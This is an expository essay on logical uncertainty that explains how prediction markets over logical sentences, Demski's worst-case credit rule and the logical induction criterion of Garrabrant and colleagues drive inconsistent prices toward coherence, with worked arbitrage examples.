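# Logical uncertainty and arbitrage: how markets over logical propositions handle inconsistent beliefs

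## Logical sentences as things to bet on

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things a reasoner already knows. A mathematician who accepts the axioms of arithmetic may not know whether the twin prime conjecture follows from them, but she can be more or less confident that it does. One way to put numbers on such opinions is to imagine a market in logical sentences. Traders buy and sell shares that are worth $1 if a given sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the price of a share represents the degree of belief in the sentence.

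Prices in such a market can be inconsistent. A sentence and its negation may together cost 90 cents, or $1.30, although exactly one of them is true. Traders who notice this may be able to profit, and their trades then make the prices consistent again. Whether they can profit depends on the market's rules about when a bet pays, how much a trader may spend in the meantime, and what happens to a bet on a sentence that is never proved or disproved.

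### Uncertainty about what is already implied

Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, asks for the 10^100th digit of pi. Most people would give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about one in ten. The definition of pi fixes this digit, so nothing about it is random, and only a lack of computing power keeps anyone from finding it. No theorem supports the one-in-ten figure either, since mathematicians have not proved that the ten digits appear equally often in pi in the long run.

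Mathematicians hold graded opinions of this kind all the time. The prime number theorem suggests 1/ln N as a first estimate of the probability that a large number N is prime, which is about one in 230 for a 100-digit number. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) write that when Yitang Zhang published a bound on the gaps between primes in 2014, they felt tempted to raise their confidence in the twin prime conjecture but had no principled way to work out by how much.

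Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish logical uncertainty from ordinary uncertainty using the example of a computer with an input wire and an output wire. A person who knows the program may be unsure of the output because the input came from a coin toss she did not see. Or she may be unsure because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd, and she has not worked that out. She would have to look at the coin to resolve the first uncertainty, but she could resolve the second just by thinking for longer.

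Probability theory can represent uncertainty about the coin but not about the digit, because of a rule that few people would want to give up: if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let B be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7", and suppose that it is true. In logic, an implication fails only when its premise is true and its conclusion is false, so every sentence implies B, including "1 + 1 = 2". B must then be at least as probable as "1 + 1 = 2", so B is certain. The same reasoning applies to every other digit, so a person who fully obeys the rule is already sure of all of them. Philosophers call such a reasoner logically omniscient. I. J. Good had seen the problem by 1950.

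Yuan gives a more general version. Suppose a reasoner assigns probabilities to sentences under three conditions: a trivial truth gets probability 1, equivalent sentences get the same probability, and P(A) always equals P(A and B) + P(A and not-B). If the reasoner also gives probability 1 to the axioms of a theory, the assignment amounts to a probability distribution over the theory's models, the mathematical structures in which those axioms hold. A provable sentence holds in every model, so its probability is 1 from the start. The reasoner can be uncertain only about sentences that hold in some models and fail in others, which rules out uncertainty about the digits of pi. Bayes' theorem does not help, because it describes how to revise beliefs on learning something that had a probability below 1, and this reasoner already gave the result of any calculation probability 1.

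### Shares, prices and debts

A market maker sets the prices, takes the other side of every trade and decides how much each trader may spend. If the price of A is 50 cents, anyone may buy a share in A from the market maker or sell one to it for 50 cents.

Bruno de Finetti proposed in 1937 that such prices are probabilities. *Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium* (Nau and McCardle, 1991) restates his definition: a person's probability for an event is the price at which she is equally willing to buy or sell a share that pays $1 if the event occurs. If shares in A trade at 50 cents, someone who thinks A is 80 percent likely expects to gain 30 cents on every share she buys, and someone who thinks it is 30 percent likely expects to gain 20 cents on every share she sells. Only someone who thinks A is 50 percent likely has no reason to trade at that price.

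Prices match beliefs less closely in real markets. A farmer whom a drought would ruin has more use for a dollar in a dry year, so she may pay more for a ticket on drought than her probability of drought would justify. Nau and McCardle describe the resulting prices as products of belief and the value of extra money in each outcome. This complication doesn't arise in the literature on logical uncertainty, where markets measure value only in dollars.

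A bet on a logical sentence needs an event that closes it. In the framework of Garrabrant and colleagues, that event comes from a deductive process, a procedure that adds proved sentences to a published list day by day, much as mathematicians might submit machine-checked proofs to an official database. Roughly, if and when a sentence A appears on the list, whoever sold a share in A owes its holder $1. This payment, called the settlement, closes the bet.

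A trader may also sell a share she does not own, which is called a short sale. She receives the price of the share at once and owes $1 if the sentence turns out to be true. A cautious market maker will ask for collateral, money she sets aside to cover that debt.

*Logical Induction* gives an example that combines purchases with short sales. Shares in "1 + 1 = 2" cost 90 cents, shares in "1 + 1 ≠ 2" cost 5 cents, and shares in Goldbach's conjecture (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) cost 98 cents. A trader who knows basic arithmetic and has doubts about Goldbach's conjecture buys four shares in the first sentence and sells short three in the second and one in the third. She pays $3.60 and receives $1.13, a net cost of $2.47. The four shares she bought are worth $4, and the three she sold in "1 + 1 ≠ 2" will never cost her anything, so she gains 53 cents if Goldbach's conjecture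 is true and $1.53 if it is false. If the market required full collateral, however, she would have to set aside $4 for her short sales, including $3 in case "1 + 1 ≠ 2" were proved.

### Coherent prices and the Dutch book argument

Prices are coherent if some probability distribution over consistent worlds could produce them. Two consequences matter most for what follows:

- P(A) + P(not-A) = 1, because exactly one of the two sentences is true.
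- P(A) ≤ P(B) whenever A implies B, because B holds in every world in which A holds.

Prices that break either rule allow arbitrage, a set of trades that makes money however the uncertain questions turn out. If A and not-A together cost 90 cents, a trader buys both and holds a pair worth exactly $1. If they cost $1.30, she sells both, owes exactly $1 and keeps 30 cents. For the second rule, suppose that A implies B, but A costs 60 cents and B costs 45. The trader buys a share in B and sells a share in A, which leaves her with 15 cents. Three cases are possible, since A cannot be true while B is false.

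| Case | Cash in hand | Value of the share in B | Debt on the share in A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both true | 15¢ | $1 | $1 | 15¢ |
| B true, A false | 15¢ | $1 | 0 | $1.15 |
| A and B both false | 15¢ | 0 | 0 | 15¢ |

A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look fair to a person but together guarantee her a loss. A bookmaker can make one against anyone whose degrees of belief are incoherent. Frank Ramsey mentioned the danger in passing in "Truth and Probability", and de Finetti later turned it into a theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* lays out the reasoning philosophers have built on it. A person who believes A to degree q should find a bet on A at price q acceptable in either direction. If her degrees of belief violate the axioms of probability, some set of bets at her own prices guarantees her a loss. In 1955, R. Sherman Lehman and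 John Kemeny each proved the converse, that no such set exists if her degrees of belief satisfy the axioms. The argument concludes that they ought to satisfy them.

A supplement of the same title in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a minimal example. An agent believes S to degree 0.51 and not-S to degree 0.51, so she will pay 51 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if S is true and 51 cents for one that pays $1 if S is false. The two tickets cost her $1.02 and exactly one of them pays, so she loses two cents whether or not S is true.

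The theorem and its converse both follow from one fact about linear inequalities, which Nau and McCardle prove in a few lines. Given a finite set of possible outcomes and a collection of bets that a person will accept singly and in combination, either some combination of the bets loses money in every outcome, or some probability distribution gives each bet an expected value of at least zero. A person who offers no arbitrage therefore bets as if she had calculated with probabilities.

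Critics have found gaps in the argument from the Dutch book theorem to the rule that beliefs should be coherent. An incoherent person can decline to bet. Alan Hájek has also pointed out that reversing the bets that guarantee her a loss would guarantee her a gain, so she could profit if a bookmaker offered her the reversed bets. Neither objection helps a market maker much, because she has promised to trade at the listed prices and her customers choose which side to take. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about anyone who must bet against an opponent trying to maximize his own profit.

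A "sure loss" in the theorem also depends on the bets being settled. Coin tosses and horse races soon settle the bets placed on them, but a bet on a logical sentence A may stay open. A proof of A may be a century away, or A may be undecidable, meaning that the theory in use can prove neither A nor not-A. If A is undecidable, a trader who bought both shares for 90 cents owns a pair worth $1 in every consistent world, but no one ever pays her the dollar.

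### Reasoners with limited time

Even when bets settle promptly, no reasoner with limited time can meet the standard set by the Dutch book argument. Ellery Eells observed in 1990 that a bookmaker needs only one logical fact that the other party lacks to guarantee a profit. If he has computed the 87,653rd digit of pi and she has not, she might give the correct digit a modest probability of one in ten. He can then buy a share in that digit from her for 10 cents and collect $1, so she is sure to lose money.

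She could protect herself by computing the digit too. *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking 2012, reprinted from 1967) opens with this case. A person who must bet on a remote digit of pi has to compute it to comply fully with the theory, even when the computation costs more than the prize. For logical truth in general, no amount of money would be enough, because no mechanical procedure decides, for every sentence, whether it is a logical truth. It is also doubtful that compliance would always be reasonable. Suppose a person must name a probability to bet at for a sentence that she knows is either logically true or logically false. She avoids a sure loss only if she names 0 or 1 and guesses right, but one half may describe her evidence far better.

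Hacking's remedy was to relax the rules so that they bind a person only as far as her own logical knowledge reaches. She must keep P(A) ≤ P(B) only once she knows that A implies B. This removes the absurdity, but Garrabrant and colleagues object that it gives her no guidance before she finds the proof, which is the only time she needs it. Their own proposal, logical induction, limits the bookmaker instead. Prices meet its standard if no trader with a fast enough algorithm can win unlimited amounts by trading at them while risking only a limited amount.

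### The bet on not-A after a proof of A

Limiting the bookmaker's computing power does not solve the problem of settling bets. Suppose the deductive process publishes a proof of A. Everyone who holds a share in A receives $1, and the price of A goes to $1. A share in not-A is now worthless, but the bet formally remains open because the contract pays $1 when not-A is proved and has no clause for when A is proved.

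Suppose not-A traded at 70 cents before A was proved and still does. A and not-A now cost $1.70 together, so the obvious trade is to sell not-A. For each share she sells, a trader receives 70 cents and owes up to $1, so full collateral requires her to lock up the 70 cents plus 30 cents of her own. If the theory is consistent, not-A will never be proved and she will never have to pay, but nothing will release her collateral either. If she starts with $30, she can sell a hundred shares before she has no money left to trade with.

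In 2021, a reader commenting on Abram Demski's post about counterfactuals asked what stops the market from pricing not-A at 70 cents forever if a proof of A does not settle the bet on not-A. The answer depends on how the market maker values a trader's holdings before they pay out.

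## Crediting traders with their worst case: ideal markets and betting markets

The reader was Bunthut, a pseudonymous member of the Alignment Forum, a research discussion site that collects the exchange under *All of Bunthut's Comments + Replies*. Demski had remarked, in the thread under his own post *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), that prices soon go to $1 for proved sentences and to zero for refuted ones, because traders collect $1 a share on proved sentences and nothing on refuted ones. Bunthut's question exposed a gap in this explanation. No payout occurs when a sentence is refuted, so a proof of A doesn't release a trader who has sold not-A short.

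Demski's answer changes how much the market maker lets each trader spend, but not the contract itself. He warned that his view may have moved away from the one in *Logical Induction*, so the rule should be attributed to him.

### What a trader may spend

The market maker first lists worlds, each of which assigns true or false to every sentence that matters for the trader's bets. It then crosses out any world that breaks the rules of propositional logic (the logic of "not", "and", "or" and "if") or conflicts with a sentence on the deductive process's published list. The remaining worlds are the plausible ones.

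Next the market maker works out what the trader would have in each plausible world if it were the real one. This is her cash, plus $1 for every share she holds in a true sentence, minus $1 for every share in a true sentence that she has sold short. The smallest of these totals is her worst-case value, and she may spend that much, whether or not any of her bets has paid out. In symbols, if she has c dollars and q_i shares in sentence i (a negative number for a short sale), her worst-case value is

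min over plausible worlds w of [ c + Σ q_i · w(i) ],

where w(i) is 1 if sentence i is true in w and 0 if it is false. The cash term c can be negative, because the rule allows her to buy on credit.

In Demski's example, a trader has no cash and holds two bets, one that pays $10 if A is true and one that pays $2 if B is true.

| World | Bet on A | Bet on B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both true | $10 | $2 | $12 |
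| Only A true | $10 | 0 | $10 |
| Only B true | 0 | $2 | $2 |
| Neither true | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At first all four worlds are plausible. She would have nothing in the last one, where A and B are both false, so she may spend nothing. Then the deductive process publishes "A or B", which rules out that world. Her smallest total in the remaining worlds is $2, so she may spend $2, even though neither bet has paid and nobody knows which will. If the process then published "not B", only the second world, where A is true and B is false, would remain, and she could spend $10.

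The trader's credit doesn't depend on probabilities. Even if A trades at 99 cents and everyone expects the $10 bet to pay, she gets credit for only $2 as long as a world with A false and B true remains on the list. Suppose she spends the $2 on four shares in an unrelated sentence C at 50 cents each, which leaves her cash at minus $2. In the world where only B is true, her bet on B exactly covers that debt, so her worst-case value is zero and she has to stop spending.

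A new proof can only remove worlds, so it never lowers the minimum, provided that at least one world remains. The market maker therefore never has to withdraw credit because of a theorem. Credit based on market prices would be less stable. If the market maker had valued the bet on A at $9.90 because A was priced at 99 cents, and the price then dropped to 40 cents, the trader might already have spent money that her bets no longer covered.

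### The gambler who is "good for it"

Demski compares this to a bookie who lets a gambler bet without putting down money because the gambler is "good for it". The bookie knows the gambler's existing bets and the logical facts discovered so far, and can see that together they guarantee the gambler enough to pay.

This would be reasonable at a racetrack, where races finish and winning bets get paid. Demski admits that logical bets may never pay out, so a realistic market maker should not count on the money. In the example, someone has proved "A or B", but perhaps no one will ever prove A or prove B. The trader would then owe $2 forever while holding two bets that are together worth at least $2 but never pay out.

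He keeps the rule anyway, because it lets traders arbitrage contradictory beliefs. He suggests that an ideal prediction market differs from "a mere betting market" because a trader can spend the payout that logic already guarantees her, not only the money she has in hand.

Demski's market is a calculation that a reasoner carries out to arrive at degrees of belief, and its dollars measure how much influence each trader has on the prices. The reasoner can lend on these terms, which a casino would refuse, because an unpaid debt ruins no one. The harm, if any, is that the reasoner gives traders influence for winnings that never arrive.

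### A gap of ten cents under both rules

Suppose a share in A costs 60 cents and a share in not-A costs 30 cents. One of each costs 90 cents in total and is worth $1 in every plausible world. A trader has $100 and no opinion about A.

In a betting market she can buy 111 pairs for $99.90. If anyone ever proves or disproves A, one share of each pair pays and she collects $111. Until then she has ten cents left to trade with. She could sell the pairs, but at unchanged prices she would only get her $99.90 back. Demski makes a similar point about shares in undecidable sentences, whose only payoff is what someone else will pay for them later.

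The trade's appeal to her therefore depends on how long she expects to wait. If a proof arrives within a month, she makes 11 percent and can trade again. If it takes ten years, she gains about 1 percent a year and may well have a better use for $100. The prices could stay at 60 and 30 cents for a long time even if every trader knew they were inconsistent.

In an ideal market she doesn't have to wait. Counting fractions of a share, her first $100 buys 111.11 pairs. These are worth $111.11 whether A is true or false, so the market maker lets her spend that amount. She buys another 123.46 pairs on credit. She now owns 234.57 pairs and owes $111.11, so her worst-case value is $123.46, and she can spend that too.

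| Round | Spends | Pairs held | Owes for purchases | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100.00 | 111.11 | 0 | $111.11 |
| 2 | $111.11 | 234.57 | $111.11 | $123.46 |
| 3 | $123.46 | 371.74 | $234.57 | $137.17 |
| 10 | $258.12 | 1,867.97 | $1,581.17 | $286.80 |

Every round turns each 90 cents of worst-case value into $1, so after k rounds at constant prices her worst-case value is 100/0.9^k dollars, which passes $1,000 in round 22. The rounds can follow one another immediately, and nobody has to prove anything. If the market maker valued both halves of a pair as a single order, she wouldn't even need the rounds. Each pair costs 90 cents and adds $1 in every plausible world, so her worst-case value would go up however many pairs she ordered.

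The table also shows that the market maker owes $1,581.17 after ten rounds. If A is undecidable, the pairs that back this debt will never pay out.

Prices would not stay constant while she did this. In the thread, Demski describes the market maker as setting each price where purchases and sales balance, so someone must be selling her these pairs. Suppose the same few traders sell her both shares and have $1,000 between them. Each pair brings them 90 cents and commits them to paying $1 in every plausible world, so their worst-case value drops by ten cents. They can sell 10,000 pairs before it reaches zero, and she passes that number in round 23.

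At that point nobody can afford to sell a pair for 90 cents, and the price has to rise. If a pair costs s dollars, her worst-case value grows by a factor of 1/s per round, a gain of about 5 percent at 95 cents and 1 percent at 99 cents. At $1 she gains nothing and stops buying. If the two prices add up to more than $1, she sells pairs instead, until no one is willing or able to buy at that price.

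This pressure acts only on the sum of the two prices. She would be equally content with 60 and 40 cents, 70 and 30, or 5 and 95. Where the prices settle depends on the traders who do have an opinion about A and on how much they can spend.

### The short sale of not-A

The same accounting answers Bunthut's question. Suppose the trader with $30 sold her hundred shares in not-A at 70 cents before anyone had proved A. Her own $30 and the $70 from the sale give her $100 in cash. In a world where not-A is true, she owes $100, so her worst-case value is zero. So far, the rule is as strict as full collateral.

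Then the deductive process publishes A, and the market maker crosses out every world in which not-A is true. The trader owed money only in those worlds, so she now has $100 in every world that remains. Her worst-case value rises from zero to $100, and she can spend all of it. The contract on not-A is still open, but it no longer ties up any money.

She can also keep selling not-A. Each share she sells adds 70 cents to her cash and no debt in any plausible world, so she never runs out of credit. Anyone who buys a share from her pays 70 cents for something worth nothing in every plausible world, and immediately loses 70 cents of worst-case value. Traders who keep buying not-A soon have nothing left to spend, and its price falls toward zero.

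The same applies to larger portfolios, such as the earlier one of four shares in "1 + 1 = 2" and four short sales, one of them in Goldbach's conjecture, at a net cost of $2.47. Before a proof of "1 + 1 = 2" appears on the list, the market maker must allow for a world in which the trader's four shares are worthless and she owes $4, so she needs $6.47 of her own to make the trade, just as she would under full collateral. After the proof appears, her worst remaining world is the one in which Goldbach's conjecture is true, where she gains 53 cents.

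Demski also mentions a shortcut that he thinks is probably more sensible. As soon as a proof of A arrives, the market maker could set the price of A to $1 and the price of not-A to zero. This would deal with Bunthut's case without any credit, but some contradictions involve only sentences that are still open. Suppose that "A or B" is on the list while A costs 20 cents and B costs 30. At least one of them is true, so their prices should add up to at least $1. The market maker can't reset either price, because neither A nor B has been proved or refuted. But a trader who buys one share of each, for 50 cents in total, holds at least $1 in every plausible world, and the worst-case rule gives her the credit to keep buying until the prices add up to $1.

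### What the market maker has to understand

Bunthut, who evidently also wrote the next reply under Demski's post, agreed that traders can arbitrage inconsistencies this way but found it "very questionable" because the market maker has to interpret the deductive process's output semantically, acting on what the sentences mean. If the logic turns out to be inconsistent, the market maker goes bankrupt. There might also be a sentence that is undecidable, whose undecidability is itself undecidable, and so on at every level. Bunthut suspected that this would cause something bad but wasn't sure what. These last two worries depend on what the deductive process eventually publishes, but the objection about meaning applies even if the logic is consistent and every bet is eventually settled.

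In a betting market, the market maker can settle contracts without understanding logic. It compares the text of each contract with the published list and pays $1 a share if the two match exactly. It doesn't need to know that "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence or that "or" joins two sentences. Bunthut's problem arises because this market maker treats "A" and "not-A" only as different strings, so a proof of A gives it no reason to act on contracts for not-A.

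The worst-case rule takes more work to apply. When "A or B" appears on the list, the clerk only has to pay the people who hold shares in "A or B". Demski's market maker also has to recognize that the sentence rules out the world in which A and B are both false, and then recalculate the credit of everyone who holds shares in A or in B.

Despite the word "semantically", this doesn't require understanding what the sentences are about. The market maker can break every sentence at its connectives until only parts without connectives remain, then treat each part as a unit that is either true or false. "Goldbach's conjecture is true, or 1 + 1 ≠ 2" contains two such units, "Goldbach's conjecture is true" and "1 + 1 = 2", and the second is negated. A computer can fill in a truth table for them by manipulating symbols, without using the definition of a prime number or even the fact that the sentences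 are about numbers. The procedure always ends, because on any given day the traders' bets and the published list contain only finitely many units. It may be slow, though, since the table for n units has 2^n rows, more than a billion when n is 30.

Truth tables miss some contradictions that a person would see immediately. Let G be Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and let H be the claim that one particular hundred-digit even number is the sum of two primes. Anyone who understands the word "every" knows that G implies H. But "every" is not one of the connectives of propositional logic, so the market maker treats G and H as unrelated units and counts a world where G is true and H is false as plausible.

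Suppose that G implies H, but G costs 60 cents and H costs 45. A trader who buys a share in H and sells one in G is left with 15 cents. If G were true and H false, which is impossible, she would owe $1 and have only those 15 cents to pay it with. The market maker therefore requires 85 cents of her own money for each such trade, so with $85 she can make a hundred of them. Once the deductive process publishes "G implies H", the truth table rules out the impossible case, because "implies" is a connective. Each trade is then worth at least 15 cents, she can use her $85 again, and she can keep trading for as long as the price gap lasts.

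A market maker who knows only propositional logic is therefore slow to give credit, but eventually gives it if the deductive process publishes the missing logical links. The process can do this for a theory in first-order logic, the standard logic of "every" and "some". Logicians can write the laws of first-order logic as axioms so that every proof needs only one rule of inference, the step from P and "P implies Q" to Q. Truth tables already contain that step, because Q is true in every row where P and "P implies Q" are both true. If the deductive process publishes all the axioms one after another, then for every theorem, the published sentences eventually rule out all the worlds in which it is false.

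Most of the logical work in this arrangement happens outside the market, in the deductive process, for which Garrabrant and colleagues suggest a theorem prover. The market maker only has to combine the results it receives. A trader who has proved something herself gets no credit for it until the published list establishes it, although she can bet on it with her own money. To give immediate credit for everything that follows in first-order logic, the market maker would need a mechanical test for logical truth, which does not exist.

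Part of Bunthut's objection still holds, because the rules for "not" and "or" are built into the market and traders cannot bet against them. Intuitionist mathematicians do not accept that every sentence is either true or false. One of them might refuse to pay $1 for a share in A together with a share in not-A, but the market maker would still value the pair at $1 in everybody's account and lend against it. The two prices come to add up to $1 partly because traders noticed an opportunity and partly because the market maker assumed from the start that the pair was worth $1.

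Traders could also supply the logic. *What happens with logical induction when* (Hobson, 2023) raised the possibility of giving a finite set of trading programs infinite money, and Mark Xu guessed that this could more or less replace the theorem prover. One program might buy a given axiom whenever it cost less than $1. Another might buy or sell pairs of A and not-A whenever their prices did not add up to $1. Programs with infinite money need no credit, so ideal markets and betting markets are equivalent for them. The trader with $100 stopped at 111 pairs only because she ran out of cash. With these programs trading, the market maker could go back to just balancing orders and paying out on matching strings.

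Xu pointed out that traders in logical induction have to respond continuously to prices, so a program's orders must shrink gradually as the price approaches $1 instead of stopping abruptly there. He concluded that a finite set of programs would not be enough and that it would take an infinite family, either all with infinite money or with budgets that grow without limit as their margins of error shrink.

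Even then, someone has to choose which programs get the money, and that choice would contain the same rules for "not" and "or" that Bunthut did not want to build into the market maker. Elsewhere in the thread, Demski mentions a more radical option, a version of logical induction with no logic in it, which might still come to believe strongly in a logic. Traders in such a market would presumably have to discover the link between A and not-A like any other regularity and bet on it with money they already had.

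## How logical induction removes inconsistent prices

Garrabrant and colleagues also build the rules for "not" and "or" into their market, and they value a trader's holdings separately in each world, as Demski's credit rule does, but their definitions do not limit what a trader may spend. Their only condition is that no fast enough trader can win unlimited amounts while risking a limited amount. Every result in the paper about inconsistent prices follows from this condition.

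### Days, worlds and trades

The market opens once a day, starting on day 1. Let D_n be the finite list of sentences that the deductive process has published by day n. A computer program must be able to generate these lists. In the paper's standard example, D_n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) with a proof of at most n characters.

In the paper's notation, W(A) is 1 if sentence A is true in world W and 0 if it is false, and PC(D_n) is the set of plausible worlds on day n. The market requires very little information from the deductive process. If we replaced the sentences with numbers, the pricing algorithm would receive only a stream of facts such as "#92305 or #19666 is true".

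The price of a sentence A on day n is P_n(A), a fraction between 0 and 1 that a program can compute. A trader responds to the prices with a trading strategy, which is a formula for an order. For a finite number of sentences it gives the number of shares to buy (or to sell, if the number is negative) as a function of all prices up to and including that day's. If the formula tells her to buy x shares in A, she pays x · P_n(A), so in world W the trade changes her total by

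x · (W(A) − P_n(A)).

Buying a share of A for 40 cents adds 60 cents to a trader's total in worlds where A is true and subtracts 40 cents in worlds where A is false. In each world, an order for shares of several sentences is worth the sum of the gains and losses on those shares.

In one strategy in the paper, a trader compares the prices of A and not-not-A, then buys shares in the cheaper one and sells the same number in the more expensive one. The number of shares equals the price difference in dollars. If A costs 50 cents and not-not-A costs 30, she buys 0.2 shares in not-not-A and sells 0.2 shares in A. The two sentences are true in the same worlds, so she gains four cents whether or not A is true.

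The number of shares has to vary continuously with the prices, which is the requirement Xu mentioned.

### Unlimited gains from limited risk

A trader is a sequence of strategies T_1, T_2, T_3 and so on, one for each day. She starts with nothing, and on day n her total in world W, with cash, shares and debts all counted, is W(T_1 + … + T_n). She exploits the market if the set of all these totals,

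{ W(T_1 + … + T_n) : n ≥ 1 and W in PC(D_n) },

has a lower bound but no upper bound.

Suppose that "1 + 1 = 2" costs 50 cents every day and a trader buys one share a day. If the deductive process publishes the sentence on day 100, then on day 99 there is still a plausible world in which her shares are worthless and she has lost $49.50. On day 100, all her shares become worth $1 in every plausible world, which puts her $50 ahead, and she gains another 50 cents every day after that. Her losses never exceed $49.50 and her gains grow without limit, so she exploits the market.

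The lower bound has to hold in every world that was plausible on the day in question. The test for unlimited gains is easier to pass because it requires only that, for any amount of money, her total is larger on some day in some world plausible that day. The world can be different for each amount, and no bet has to pay out. The trader who keeps buying A and B for 50 cents the pair once "A or B" is on the list therefore exploits the market, even if neither sentence is ever proved or disproved.

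A sequence of prices meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. A trader is efficiently computable if a program can write out its strategy for day n within a number of steps that is polynomial in n, such as 10n³. The computing time can therefore increase each day, but not exponentially.

Without a limit on traders' computing time, no computable prices could prevent exploitation. For each day n, let X_n be the sentence "the price of X_n on day n is below 50 cents". A trader with unlimited time can run the market's pricing program herself before trading. If the price will be below 50 cents, X_n is true and she buys a share. Otherwise X_n is false and she sells one. She gains at least 50 cents either way, and if she waits for each sentence to be decided before betting on the next, she never has more than $1 at stake.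 A trader with limited time can't do this if the pricing program is too slow for her to run, so a logical inductor needs more computing time than the traders it has to withstand. Garrabrant and colleagues limited traders to polynomial time largely for mathematical convenience. A stricter limit would allow faster pricing programs, but their prices would reflect fewer patterns.

### A sentence and its negation

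Suppose that the prices of A and not-A add up to less than 1 − ε on infinitely many days, where ε is some positive fraction such as 0.1. On day i a trader buys x_i shares in each of them. She sets x_i to 1 if the sum is at most 1 − ε and to 0 if it is at least 1 − ε/2, and between these points she reduces it in a straight line, so that the strategy is continuous. Exactly one of the two sentences is true in every plausible world, so each pair is worth $1 and her total on day n is

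Σ x_i · (1 − P_i(A) − P_i(not-A)), summed over the days i from 1 to n.

This figure is the same in every plausible world. She buys only when a pair costs less than $1, so no term is negative and her total never falls below zero. Each of the infinitely many days on which a pair costs less than 1 − ε adds more than ε, so her total grows without limit. Her formula is short and hardly changes from day to day, so she is efficiently computable. She therefore exploits the market, and the prices are not a logical inductor.

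In a logical inductor, the sum can therefore fall below 1 − ε on only finitely many days, for any ε > 0. The same argument with a trader who sells pairs shows that the sum can exceed 1 + ε on only finitely many days, so the sum of the two prices converges to $1.

The proof never assumes that A is decidable. The criterion counts the trader's gain on each pair even if no pair ever pays.

### An implication that needs a proof

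In the earlier case, A implies B, but A costs 60 cents and B costs 45. A trader sells one share in A and buys one in B every day. As long as a world where A is true and B is false remains plausible, each day's pair of trades loses 85 cents in that world.

Suppose the deductive process publishes "A implies B" on day 1,000. On day 999, the trader's worst-case value is −$849.15. On day 1,000, every world where A is true and B is false is ruled out, and each of her thousand trades is worth at least 15 cents in the remaining worlds. Her worst-case value jumps to $150 and rises by 15 cents a day after that. She exploits the market even though her worst-case value had fallen to almost −$850, because the definition of exploitation requires a lower bound but doesn't restrict how low it may be.

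For arguments of this kind, Garrabrant and colleagues use a more cautious trader, which does not trade until the list contains the logical facts it needs. They write its starting day into its program as a constant. The argument works even if nobody knows the right day in advance, because the criterion covers every efficient trader, including those that nobody could identify beforehand.

If the theory does not prove that A implies B, a world with A true and B false stays plausible forever. In that world the trader's total falls by 85 cents every day with no lower bound, so she doesn't exploit the market. A can then cost more than B without the prices being inconsistent.

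### The limiting prices

These arguments constrain only the sums and differences of prices, so the price of A could still swing up and down forever while the price of not-A swung the other way. A trader could exploit this by buying A below 40 cents and selling it above 60, gaining at least 20 cents a share on each swing.

However, the trader has to limit her holdings. If she bought 10 shares in the first slump, 100 in the second and 1,000 in the third, she would make money on every batch, but she would risk more each time, with no limit on her possible losses. The trader in the published proof never holds more than one share. Since no such trader can exploit a logical inductor, the price of every sentence A converges to a limit, P_∞(A).

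The limiting prices are fully coherent. In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman showed that prices come from a probability distribution over consistent worlds if they meet three conditions:

- Every theorem costs $1.
- Every sentence that the theory refutes costs nothing.
- If the theory proves that A and B are not both true, "A or B" costs as much as A and B together.

If the limiting prices broke one of these conditions, some trader could profit by making the same trade every day after some point. This proof, like the others, assumes that the theory is consistent.

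The criterion also has a consequence that doesn't involve arbitrage. Suppose the price of A tends to zero although the theory never refutes A. A trader can buy one share once the price is below 50 cents, another once it is below 25 cents, and so on. She never spends more than $1 in total, but the number of shares she holds grows without bound. A world in which A is true always remains plausible, and each share is worth $1 in that world, so she exploits the market. Her gain isn't guaranteed, since A may be false, in which case she loses what she spent. The criterion rules out this exploitation, so the limiting price of a sentence is zero only if the theory refutes it. By a similar argument, the limiting price is $1 only if the theory proves the sentence.

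### Coherence before the proofs arrive

A reasoner whose beliefs become coherent in the limit can still judge any open question poorly. It might be certain that a program outputs 0 on input 7 and equally certain that it outputs 1, and correct this only after running the program. Its beliefs would still be coherent in the limit, but they would not have helped anyone predict the output before the run.

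The logical induction criterion rules out persistent mispricing across whole families of sentences. For example, a very slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, even though no general proof of this exists. For each input n, there are three sentences, one for each possible output, and exactly one is true. On day n, a trader checks the prices of the three sentences about input n. If they add up to less than $1 − ε, she buys one share in each. She then waits until the set is worth $1 in every plausible world before buying another, so she never has more than one set at stake. If she kept finding such opportunities forever, she would exploit the market, which the criterion forbids. The day-n prices of the three sentences about input n must therefore add up to nearly $1 once n is large enough. This holds even if the deductive process needs a million years to confirm that the output on input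 n is 0, 1 or 2.

Garrabrant and colleagues call this learning in a timely manner. They extend the result to every linear relation between truth values that a program can write down efficiently. For example, suppose there is a series of groups of seven sentences, and exactly three sentences in each group are true. In later groups, the prices add up to about $3 long before anyone knows which three sentences are true.

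The prices of single theorems behave similarly. If a fast method generates a sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n tends to $1 as n grows, however long its proof is. The paper compares the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results to start trusting the next ones. The convergence result doesn't specify how large n must be before the price is close to $1.

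### How the market maker finds prices

The criterion would be useless if no computable prices met it. To find such prices, the market maker has to resolve a circular dependency, because each day's orders depend on that day's prices and the prices should take account of the orders.

Suppose that there is one sentence, A, and one trader, who wants to buy T(p) = 2 · (0.6 − p) shares when the price is p. She would buy 1.2 shares if they were free and none at 60 cents, and at $1 she would sell 0.8. The paper defines an adjustment rule that replaces each price p with

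f(p) = max(0, min(1, p + T(p))).

Adding a number of shares to a price makes no economic sense, but the rule is useful. *Existence Proof of Logical Inductor* (Fletcher, 2017) explains that it raises the price where the trader would buy and lowers it where she would sell. A price that the rule leaves unchanged is called a fixed point. In this example, the fixed point is 60 cents, where she does not trade.

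Other traders may trade at the fixed point, but they can't profit from it in any world. If a trader buys one share at any price, then f(p) is 1 for every p, and the market maker charges her $1 for something worth at most $1. If she sells one share at any price, the price is $0, and she receives nothing for taking on a possible debt. A price strictly between $0 and $1 can be a fixed point only if she doesn't trade at it.

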